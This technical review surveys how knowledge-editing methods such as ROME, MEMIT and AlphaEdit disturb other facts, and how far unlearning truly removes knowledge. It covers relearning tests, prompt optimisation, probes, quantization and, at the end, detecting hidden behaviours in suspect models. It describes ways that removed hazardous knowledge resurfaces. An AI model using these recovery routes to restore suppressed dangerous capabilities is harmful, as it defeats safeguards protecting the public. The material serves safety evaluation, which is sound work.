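The best-known knowledge-editing methods use a formula, instead of further training, to change the weights of one or a few layers. They usually install the new answer, but they also unintentionally change other answers. These side effects occur even though a single fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, takes only a few bits and so should be the easiest kind of knowledge to edit cleanly.

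### A layer as a store of keys and values

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first used a technique called causal tracing to look for the activations that carry a fact. They recorded the activations of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then added random noise to the subject's name, so that the model tended to lose the answer, and restored the recorded activations one at a time. If restoring an activation brings back "Seattle", that activation presumably carries information about the fact.

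Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject.

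An MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a non-linear function, turns the incoming activation into a list of numbers called the key, which at the end of a name represents the subject. The second matrix, W, multiplies the key k to give a value, Wk, which carries the subject's properties to later layers. ROME (rank-one model editing), the method that Meng and colleagues built on this picture, changes W in three steps:

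1. It finds the subject's key, k*, by averaging the keys that the name produces after various short random texts.
2. It searches for a value, v*, that makes the model give the new answer, such as Paris, without much changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes W so that k* produces v*.

The last step uses the formula

new W = W + (v* − Wk*) dᵀ / (d·k*), where d = C⁻¹k*.

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions are common among keys. The term v* − Wk* is the difference between the desired value and the current one. The update adds exactly this difference to the value for k*. It also adds the difference, multiplied by (d·k)/(d·k*), to the value for any other key k, so another subject is unaffected only if d·k is zero for its key.

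### How one edit changes other facts

Suppose keys have two dimensions, values are single numbers, and W = (1, 3). The layer stores four subjects whose keys form two perpendicular pairs, so C is a multiple of the identity matrix and cancels out of the formula. Changing the value for the key (1, 0) from 1 to 6 adds (5, 0) to W, making it (6, 3).

| Key | Value before | Share of the edit it receives | Value after |
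|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 0.6 | 6 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | −1 | 0.8 | 3 |

The subject with the perpendicular key keeps its value, while the other two change by 3 and 4. Setting the edited value to 0 instead of 6 would change them by only −0.6 and −0.8, so the harm depends on both the size of the edit and the overlap between keys.

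Overlapping keys alone do not cause this. If the layer stored only the subjects with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), C would no longer cancel, and the formula would give W = (6, −0.75). The edited subject would then have the value 6, and the other would keep its value of 3. The formula can avoid all interference when there are no more keys than dimensions and no key is a linear combination of the others. Under superposition, there are more keys than dimensions, so some interference is unavoidable.

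Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended the calculation to a series of edits. After n edits, the value for an untouched fact j has changed by

p₁ⱼ × gap₁ + p₂ⱼ × gap₂ + … + pₙⱼ × gapₙ,

where pᵢⱼ is the share of edit i that fact j receives, as in the table. They measured these shares for every pair among 128 facts in 11 models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. Every layer of every model had some overlap. Most shares were close to zero, but a few were large. Within a family of models, the shares generally clustered more tightly around zero as size increased, so larger models should suffer less interference.

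In the first layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the share was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, so an edit there that made French the native language of one would do the same for the other. The share was also 1.00 for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". Hu and colleagues think such pairs have closely related meanings, but some of the overlap may just reflect spelling. The names in each pair have similar endings, and keys come from the last token of a name, which the model has barely combined with the earlier tokens by the first layer.

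Hu and colleagues call superposition the fundamental reason that long series of edits fail, and argue that interference grows in proportion to the number of edits. That seems too strong, because the shares they measured average about zero and so should partly cancel. If each share is 0.01 in size and the gaps are equal, the effects of 10,000 edits add up to 100 times one gap when they all push the same way, but typically to only about one gap when their signs are random.

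This interference does not prove the damage claim in general, because an editor could also change the earlier weights that produce the keys. The same is true of other linear edits of a fixed layer.

### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested how a long series of edits affects GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They took four random sets of 1,000 false statements from the CounterFact dataset, such as one giving Porto a new twin city, and used the editing method ROME to insert each set one statement at a time.

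At first nearly every ROME edit worked, but the model's answers about similar subjects steadily got worse and it began to lose earlier edits. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit would make the model lose almost all the earlier edits, fail ordinary language tests and stop accepting new edits. Such an edit ruined the model even when it was made first, and it changed the layer's weights about 400 times as much as a normal edit did. The paper called this a fundamental limitation of ROME.

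Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the problem to a programming error in the published code, which used the averaged key in some parts of the formula and the key from the plain prompt in others. The denominator d·k* is always positive when the same key is used throughout, but it can come close to zero when the two keys are mixed, which probably explains the enormous updates.

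The corrected code made 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J without a collapse, and the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 97.9 percent of cases, compared with 62.4 percent for the original code. But the edits still gradually damaged what the model had learned about similar subjects. When the researchers made each edit on a fresh copy of the model, the true answer for similar subjects stayed more probable than the newly installed one 80.6 percent of the time. After all 5,000 edits to the same copy, this figure was 59.5 percent. Interference would produce this kind of gradual decline, but ROME's sudden collapse is not evidence about how networks store facts.

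Another method, MEMIT, spreads each change over several layers and can install many facts in one calculation. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), it added 10,000 true facts to GPT-J at once, and the model then answered 96.7 percent of them correctly. When Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli used MEMIT to install false facts one at a time, GPT-J collapsed after about 1,400. The false fact that triggered the collapse did not cause one when it was installed first, so the earlier edits contributed in this case. True facts are easier to install than false ones, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the number of facts is not the only limit. Installing the facts together may also help, because a single calculation can take all the new keys into account.

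### Confining edits to unused directions

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the interference problem directly. It collects the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds their null space, the directions along which the keys have no component. It then removes the part of each update outside the null space, so the update does not change the values of the retained keys.

Suppose keys have three dimensions and every retained key has a third component of zero. An editor wants to raise the value for the key (0.6, 0, 0.8) by 4. Adding 5 to the third weight does this, since 5 × 0.8 = 4, and leaves every retained value unchanged.

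However, a null space with r dimensions can hold at most r arbitrary new values exactly. For example, if a second subject to be edited has the key (0, 0.6, 0.8), the first edit has also raised its value by 4, and the editor can't reverse this without disrupting the first edit or changing the weights in directions that the retained keys use. The two-dimensional example above has no null space because its keys already use both dimensions.

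In a real layer, the keys have at least a small component in almost every direction, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures the retained keys' overall strength in that direction, is at most 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only facts whose keys resemble those in the sample.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the original 98.9 percent of the time with AlphaEdit and 65.7 percent with MEMIT. The score on similar subjects fell from 89.5 percent to 67.9 with AlphaEdit and to 51.6 with MEMIT. In theory, AlphaEdit preserves the model's outputs for retained keys perfectly. In this test it prevented much of the damage seen with MEMIT, but the score still fell by more than 20 points.

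Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed these results in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows how often each model preferred the new answer. Random preferences would give 50 percent.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
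| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may be full by about 5,000 edits, but that would not explain why GPT-J recovered almost completely, or why four models of different sizes fell to nearly the same score. They acknowledge that the recovery may come from a fault in the evaluation.

Their tests of general ability are easier to interpret. Scores were largely stable up to 3,000 edits. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1 on MMLU and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on a reading test, while GPT-J's scores had declined only slightly. The edited models also tended to write incoherent text after as few as 2,000 edits, and the researchers could not tell whether the editing or the published code caused this. Scores that only compare the probabilities of two answers may not reveal this kind of damage.

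The results also depend on the model. On Qwen2.5 3B, 2,000 edits lowered the score on similar subjects only from 84.0 to 80.0 percent. On Gemma 2 2B, most of the edits failed, possibly because an extra normalisation step after the MLP rescales whatever the edit adds.

A few thousand edits may not be enough to remove a hazardous subject. The WMDP benchmark alone has 3,668 questions, and answering one of them may require several facts.

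### Where a fact is and where an edit works

ROME edits the middle layers because causal tracing points to them on average. If facts are stored where tracing points, tracing an individual fact should predict the best layer for editing it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J knew, editing each at nine different layers.

Tracing where a fact is stored did not reliably predict how well ROME could edit it. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. This is partly because ROME achieved on average more than 96 percent of the possible change at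 every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain.

Each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read, so an edit can presumably succeed by adding a signal for the new answer that is strong enough to outweigh a fact stored elsewhere. The old fact may then still be in the weights. Hase and colleagues also tried four variants of the editing task, including one that erased the fact instead of replacing it. Tracing was related to editing success in only one variant, which used the same noisy prompts as the tracing, and even there, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

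In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on methods that restrict unlearning to selected weights. They reject the assumption that changing the right weights by itself indicates effective removal. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful that locating the mechanism behind a capability can make removal more precise.

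Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, which complicates studies like these. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by choosing the location themselves. They further trained two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on personal details of 1,200 invented people in six groups. Training on text about a group could change only that group's randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights, while training on ordinary text could change all of them. The people to forget came from three groups, and the people to retain came from the other three.

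The researchers then scored each unlearning method by how well its changes targeted the weights that held the unwanted details. A score of 0.5 means the changes targeted those weights no better than chance, and 1 means they targeted them perfectly. When the task was to remove email addresses from the smaller model, SimNPO, a leading gradient-based method, removed them almost as well as any method tested, judging by the model's answers, but it scored only 0.515. A simple version of gradient ascent scored 0.915, largely because it was given the weights to change.

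It is more useful to compare how much each model leaked after further training. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each model on details of other people, then asked up to 200 times for each of 100 forgotten addresses. The method that was given the facts' location in the network leaked the fewest addresses. AlphaEdit leaked many, and its stronger settings had damaged the retained details almost as much as the forgotten ones. For phone numbers and driving licences, though, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the method that was given the location.

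LACUNA is evidence against the damage claim for isolated facts. The informed method kept the retained details largely intact and reduced general performance only moderately, even though ordinary text had also trained the weights it changed. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* treats the location of knowledge and its entanglement as separate properties, and in LACUNA, knowing the location was enough to do well despite some sharing of weights. But the training in LACUNA had kept details about the two sets of people in separate weights. LACUNA acknowledges that ordinary models may not store memories in such specific places, and recommends confining sensitive data to chosen weights from the start.

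### Changes that logic requires

Some side effects are correct. If an edit moves Lionel Messi to a different football team, the model's answers about his league and country of residence should probably change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these consequences ripple effects and introduces a benchmark of about 5,000 edits to test for them.

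One edit adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince. The model should then also list Prince as Carminowe's sibling, and it should include Carminowe when asked about the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson (Prince's full name) or of the founder of Paisley Park Records. When asked for the professions of Prince's siblings, it should include Carminowe's. But it should still list Tyka Nelson as Prince's sibling, and its answer about Prince's mother should not change.

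Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods usually installed the new fact but often missed its consequences. Larger models did better, and edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights, so the models could often infer a fact's consequences but did not do so from the edited weights.

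Sometimes an edit does not even carry over to a different wording. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli taught models new answers to questions, then gave them the start of a sentence that called for the same answer. The models failed to give that answer about 70 percent of the time. After an edit set Martha Neumark's birth year to 1904, one model continued "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

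These failures complicate the argument from compression. If a network stored Messi's team once and inferred his league from it when asked, a single edit would change both. If his league does not change, the network may have stored it separately, which is less compressed than assumed. Or it may store the team once but read it from a location the edit did not change. In either case, the original fact may be recoverable from the consequences that remain.

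Wanted and unwanted changes may also spread in similar ways. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that unwanted changes come mainly from correlations between a model's internal representations. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examines whether similar gradients for two facts indicate that an edit to one will correctly update the other. If both ideas are right, separating the representations more would reduce interference but could also stop an edit from reaching facts that should change.

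Only unwanted changes count as damage. If an edit to what a model stores about Prince's siblings also changes its answer about his mother, or removes his sister Tyka Nelson from the list, the edit has done damage. Failing to update a fact that follows from the edit is a different failure, because the edit has changed too little. Changes that follow logically from the edit are not damage, but a test that compares every answer with the original model's would count them as such. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, for example, if the model said that the tower is in France, the test would count it as an error.

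## What fast relearning shows about leftover knowledge

An edit can change a model's answer but leave the old fact in the weights, and an attempt to remove a whole subject can fail in the same way. When a model does badly on a subject after such an attempt but quickly regains it in a relearning test, researchers often infer that the knowledge was never removed. They are often right, but a model can also learn quickly because the test supplies the answers or because its related skills make the subject easy.

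### Copying an oracle's outputs

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues ran an experiment that removes much of this doubt. They trained a reference model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle of the same design on English alone. To remove the reference model's knowledge of Korean, they then trained it to copy the oracle's outputs on text in both languages until the two models' next-token probabilities were almost identical. Most unlearning methods aim for this kind of agreement but fall well short of it. The team also trained a model with random initial weights to copy the same oracle.

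The two students and the oracle then trained on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the oracle, while the fresh student learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same pattern appeared at every learning rate tested, and in a 300-million-parameter model meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

The two students had the same architecture and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from the first one's starting weights. Fast relearning in this case shows that something was left over, but it is less certain what. The weights may have kept Korean vocabulary and grammar, or only features that help with any second language. To separate these explanations, someone could train a model on English and Finnish, match it to the same oracle, and test whether it also learns Korean quickly.

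### Distillation and UNDO

A developer cleaning a model normally has no oracle to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore took a model that had been through ordinary unlearning and used it as the teacher, distilling it into a randomly initialized student network. The student is trained only to match the teacher's outputs, so it is unlikely to pick up knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but doesn't show in its outputs. With all three unlearning methods they tried, the student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as well as the oracle.

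How well a distilled student resists relearning depends on the quality of its teacher. Before unlearning, the arithmetic model got 87.5 percent of addition and subtraction problems right and 86.8 percent of multiplication and division problems. MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the forget set, lowered these scores to about 80 and 1.3 percent. RMU lowered them to 62 and 6.8 percent, and its distilled student was less resistant than MaxEnt's.

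Training a student from scratch takes about as much computation as training any new model. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) tries to save some of it by damaging the unlearned model instead of discarding it. Each weight changes according to

damaged weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × noise,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weight to give up, β sets the size of the noise, and the noise is a random number of the kind used to start a new network. Suppose a weight is 0.50, α is 0.6, β is 0.1 and the noise is −0.20. The damaged weight is 0.4 × 0.50 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.188. Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight, and Lee and colleagues found that β usually made little difference. Distillation from the undamaged unlearned model then repairs the network, until it is within 5 percent of the teacher on the retained task or has been through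 the training data once.

Damaging the model more made it more resistant to relearning, but repairing it took longer. For Korean, this tradeoff was roughly linear, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably, whereas arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, which may matter more than the reduced compute to a developer who can't label a whole corpus.

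These results fit the claim that durable removal cannot take much less computation than training a new model. The reduction may be even smaller than it looks, because Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, and a distillation step also has to run the teacher. By a common rule of thumb, this adds about a third to the computation per step. With batches of equal size, distilling for 60 to 80 percent as many steps as training a new model would then take about 80 to 107 percent as much computation.

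But other methods might need less computation than this one. Korean made up half of the reference model's training text, so there was a lot to remove, and removing a narrower subject might require less damage to the model. *Distance Is Not Enough* improves resistance by pruning weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set, which should take much less computation than distillation. However, it would have to match an oracle to show that removal needs less computation. A developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one can also run unlearning first with little extra computation.

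The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO, with an α of 0.25, to Gemma 2 2B and the WMDP questions. The model resisted relearning better than after ordinary unlearning, but its MMLU score was 4.88 percent lower, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off between the two. The team suspects the reason was too little repair, since it distilled on only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training used.

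### Measuring relearning in bits

Researchers usually report the speed of relearning in steps or tokens, as in the comparisons of filtered and SGTM models. A token can teach a model a lot or nothing, though, so these units say little about how much the model had to learn. The excess description length (EDL) of Donoway and colleagues measures that directly:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L.

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th training example just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. The sum in brackets is the message length in prequential coding, the method Blier and Ollivier used. The term n × L is the message length for encoding n new examples with the finished model. The difference is the information the weights gained from the training data that helps with unseen examples.

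Suppose two hypothetical models each train on 1,000 questions with four possible answers. Both start by guessing at random, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and finish with a test loss of 0.2 bits. Model A makes most of its improvement within the first ten questions, while Model B improves steadily throughout training.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the first question | 2 bits | 2 bits |
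| Loss during the first pass | 1.2 bits on average for 10 questions, then 0.2 | Falls evenly from 2 to 0.2 bits |
| Summed first-pass loss | 12 + 198 = 210 bits | 1,100 bits |
| 1,000 × final test loss | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| EDL | 10 bits | 900 bits |

Tests before or after the training can't distinguish these models. But Model A needed only 10 bits, so the training probably elicited an ability it already had, while Model B had to be taught. Ten bits can be enough when a model already has the ability, because the training only has to select which of its abilities to use for the task. If the model might respond in any of four ways, one example that provides 2 bits can be enough to select the right one.

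*Bits That Count* tested the idea on several model families, with tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out much of a model's best performance.

However, a low EDL is a sign of leftover knowledge only if performance on new questions also improves a lot. If the 1,000 answers are random, encoding them on the first pass takes 2,000 bits. Even a model that memorises them all still has a loss of 2 bits on each new question, so its EDL is 2,000 − (1,000 × 2) = 0, although it had no hidden knowledge of the answers.

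EDL also depends on the training procedure. For the same model and data, changing the learning rate can change the total. K(H|R), the number of bits needed to describe the hazardous knowledge given the rest, doesn't depend on the procedure, but nobody can compute it. So even if EDL is high under one procedure, another might restore the knowledge with fewer bits.

### When the test supplies the knowledge

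Feng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can raise a model's scores on facts it was never trained on. They made 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors and tested Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed. Training it on 100 to 500 of the questions significantly improved its accuracy on the others, although facts about one invented author should not help with questions about another. The questions must therefore contain patterns that reveal answers. If Phi-1.5 had first undergone unlearning, the same improvement would have looked like recovered knowledge.

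Feng and colleagues raise a similar doubt about prompts. In an earlier test, an automatically optimised prompt of 100 tokens brought an unlearned model to nearly 55 percent on about 1,300 WMDP biology questions. Each token was one of about 32,000, so the prompt could carry 100 × log2 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. They estimate that the correct answers amount to about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, which would fit in the prompt. That doesn't show that the prompt contained them. The search for the prompt used fewer than ten questions, so it had little access to the other answers unless it drew on the original model, whose activations it was meant to reproduce.

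They also optimised a prompt on a copy of Llama 3.2 1B that had memorised the test, then gave the prompt to the ordinary version. The score rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge, though part of the gain may have come from helping the model use biology knowledge it already had.

This objection is weaker when the training examples can't contain the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first group. For knowledge from the original training, this recovered 88 percent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. An oracle should gain almost nothing from such training except familiarity with the format. If the facts were independent, most of them must still have been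 in the weights.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on sentences structured like those in the forget set revived more knowledge than fine-tuning on text about the same topic. This fits the idea that unlearning had mainly blocked a way of answering. If fine-tuning had retaught the subject, text about the same topic should have had more effect.

Related skills are a separate problem because they can make even an oracle learn fast. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in a different notation cut the information it later needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. A model that knows the neighbouring science could likewise need few bits to learn a hazardous subject it has never seen.

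*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports results from a relearning test on image classifiers with ten classes. After the test, models retrained without one of the classes recognised between 12 and 54 percent of its pictures, depending on the class, although they had never seen any in training. The retrained models averaged about 33 percent, compared with 32 percent for models unlearned by fine-tuning and 23 percent for models unlearned with a form of gradient ascent. Without the retrained models for comparison, the unlearned models' scores would have looked like proof that unlearning had failed.

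The question format can also change whether a model appears to retain knowledge. With the optimised prompt, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9 percent accuracy when they scored the letter the model chose, but 26.3 percent when the model had to write out its answer. Fine-tuning showed a similar split, especially after negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely. The models recovered when scored by letter, but not when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' full text.

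Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* that the best audit depends on the unlearning method. They measured how closely Llama 3 8B's answers about 10 well-known people matched the correct ones. The original model scored 0.794.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | With a changed prompt | With altered activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | 0.456 | 0.805 | 0.525 |
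| Gradient ascent | 0.274 | 0.157 | 0.538 |

An auditor who tried only the changed prompt would have found the leftover knowledge in the first model but not in the second. The second model's partial recovery shows that gradient ascent had left more knowledge in place than the model's ordinary answers revealed.

### Information left in hidden states

Researchers can also look for leftover knowledge without retraining a model, by examining its hidden states, the activations that pass between its layers. The model's last step turns the final hidden state into a score for every token and then converts the scores to probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so if moving along some direction in the final hidden state does only that, information stored in that direction has no effect on the output.

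Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove this formally in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. Let ε measure how unevenly the scores change when the hidden state moves one unit along such a direction. Under their assumptions about noise, the information about the secret in the output is at most ε² times the variance of the secret's signal. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.01, that is about 0.00014 bits. The lower limit on the information in the hidden state does not depend on ε, and could be 2 bits or 20. So a method can make the outputs appear free of the secret by changing only the last step.

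They then checked real models by training a decoder on each layer's hidden states for part of the forget set and testing it on the rest. One question asked for a year from a news article. After three different unlearning methods, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave wrong years in its normal output, but the decoder read the right one, 2005, from a layer near the end. Their decoders also found a good deal of information after RMU, where the simple classifiers in the original WMDP study had found almost none. Whether a probe finds leftover knowledge therefore depends heavily on the kind of probe.

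A decoder can learn answers itself as well as read them from a model's activations. For a model like this, the decoder has about 131 million weights (32,000 tokens times 4,096 activations), and patterns shared by the training and test questions could help it as they helped Phi-1.5. Running the same decoder on an oracle would show how much of its success comes from the questions.

The same control matters for Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*. They trained classifiers to predict from a model's hidden states whether a text belonged to the forget set, and these still worked after unlearning. They then divided the information into a part found only in the original model, which counts as unlearned, and a part shared by the original and unlearned models, which they call residual knowledge. If the original's hidden states carry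 0.9 bits about membership and the two models share 0.6, unlearning has removed 0.3 bits. Models with more residual knowledge were more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the removed data, so the measure is useful. But classifiers might also separate the two groups of texts using an oracle's hidden states, simply because the texts concern different people.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) points out that comparing an unlearned model with the original shows only how much it has changed. Checking whether the change was the right one requires a comparison with retrained models. The paper uses a whole distribution of them, as the strict standard for unlearning does.

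### The same outputs from different features

An unlearned model may also learn faster than an oracle even if it contains no hidden answers. Suppose each model's output is one weight times one feature. The oracle has a weight of 2 and a feature of 1, while the unlearned model has a weight of 1 and a feature of 2, so both output 2. A training step changes the weight in proportion to the feature, so the output changes in proportion to the feature squared. If the step moves the oracle's output from 2 to 2.1, it moves the unlearned model's output from 2 to 2.4.

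Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove a general version of this in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*. When two models agree on every output but have different features, a single update to their last layers can make them disagree, and the possible disagreement grows with the difference in features. Relearning speed therefore partly measures how strongly a network represents useful features. Rosati and colleagues make a similar point with an example of a model that has no information about a task but still learns it in one step.

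They also show that removal can require learning something new. In their simplified network, training on all the data favours an easy shortcut. Deleting a tiny fraction of the data makes another feature useful, and retraining on the remaining data teaches the network that feature, which the original model never had. Gradient ascent can eventually reach the same balance of features, but in some conditions it needs almost as much training time as retraining. They prove this result about training time for one method in one small network, under the strict standard of matching what retraining would have learned. Removing a weapons skill doesn't require meeting that standard.

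Researchers used eight unlearning methods to remove 20 percent of the training pictures from an image classifier, then trained a new last layer on each resulting model to recognise flowers. Retrained models reached 90.3 percent accuracy. The unlearned models ranged from 75.5 to 89.7 percent, and those missing more of the retrained models' features generally scored lower. The original model, before any unlearning, also scored 89.7 percent. Features that work well on other tasks are therefore no evidence of removal, though losing them is damage that ordinary unlearning tests can miss.

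### Why rounding can undo unlearning

Developers often save memory by quantizing a finished model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Quantization is also an unusually clean test for leftover knowledge, because rounding the weights uses no examples of the removed subject and so can't teach it.

*QUAIL* (2026) explains why rounding can bring knowledge back. Rounding to N bits moves each weight to the nearest of about 2^N evenly spaced values. If weights range from −0.08 to 0.08, these values are 0.16/16 = 0.01 apart with 4 bits and 0.16/256 = 0.000625 apart with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes one weight from 0.0312 to 0.0330. With 4 bits, the old and new weights both round to 0.03, so the change is lost, but with 8 bits they round to different values.

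| | Original weight | Unlearned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before rounding | 0.0312 | 0.0330 |
| Rounded to 8 bits | 0.03125 | 0.033125 |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The change survives rounding to 8 bits but disappears at 4 bits. If 4-bit rounding erases the change in most weights, the rounded unlearned model is almost the same as the rounded original. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same explanation for why 8-bit rounding often preserves unlearning and 4-bit rounding often doesn't.

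*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that, on a benchmark of news articles, unlearned models showed on average about 13 percent of the original model's knowledge of the removed text, but about 54 percent after rounding their weights to 4 bits. Rounding uses only the unlearned weights, so those weights must have still contained the knowledge that reappeared.

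Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that gradient-based unlearning typically moved each weight in Llama 3.1 8B by around 0.000001, while the narrowest gap between 4-bit values was about 0.00084, or 840 times as large. Such a small change can alter a weight's rounded value only if the weight is already very close to a rounding boundary. In their tests on hazardous biology, rounding restored a few percentage points of accuracy, a much smaller effect than on the news articles.

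They argue that if a method spreads its changes over all the weights, any changes small enough to leave the model usable are erased by rounding. Their own method, MANSU, changes only about 3 percent of the weights and enlarges each change until the weight rounds to a different value. After rounding, the model's accuracy on the removed biology fell by a further 4 percentage points, and its MMLU score stayed within 3 points of the original model's.

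*KUDA* (2026), which changes a model's internal representations of the unwanted knowledge, also resisted recovery after rounding to either 8 or 4 bits, although 4-bit rounding somewhat harmed general performance. Recovery after rounding is therefore a flaw of particular methods and doesn't show that compressed knowledge is impossible to remove. Resisting recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone either, since a method could make changes large enough to survive rounding but still only block access to the knowledge.

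### Comparing an unlearned model with an oracle

A fair relearning test compares the unlearned model with an oracle of the same design, and counts the bits each needs to reach the same loss on new questions. Both should train on the same examples in the same way, preferably at several learning rates. The test questions should not be answerable from the training examples. The count should cover only the answers, because Donoway and colleagues show that learning a new format can distort the early part of the curve. If the oracle needs 900 bits and the unlearned model needs 10, the unlearned model had a head start of 890 bits. A difference of only 20 bits may be no larger than the spread between two oracles.

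The models should also start from about the same performance. After one form of gradient ascent, Lee and colleagues' language model had a loss of about 51 bits per Korean token, while guessing uniformly among Gemma's 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 18. Undoing that suppression adds to the first-pass loss, so the model could seem to need a lot of retraining even if its knowledge of Korean were intact. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* addresses this by comparing methods when their accuracy on the forget set is nearly identical.

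Even if the unlearned model and the oracle learned the removed knowledge equally fast, the result would hold only for the training procedures tested. It would be good evidence that the unlearned model gives an attacker no practical advantage over the oracle, which is probably what a developer most needs to know, but it would not prove that none of the knowledge remains in the weights.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that evaluations rely on substitutes because most real models have no oracle. One substitute is to limit how much a model can learn during the test. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close as much as half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Because so few weights can hold very little new knowledge, most of the gain must come from abilities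 the model already had.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compares a suspect model with control models of similar size. For each model, it trains a random fraction of the weights and divides the resulting score by the score from training all of them. If the suspect scores 40 with the small fraction and 80 with all its weights, its ratio is 0.5. If the controls have ratios near 0.1, the suspect probably had the behaviour before finetuning. The controls replace an oracle and are much easier to obtain, but researchers only believe that they lack the behaviour, and they may differ from the suspect in other ways that affect learning speed.

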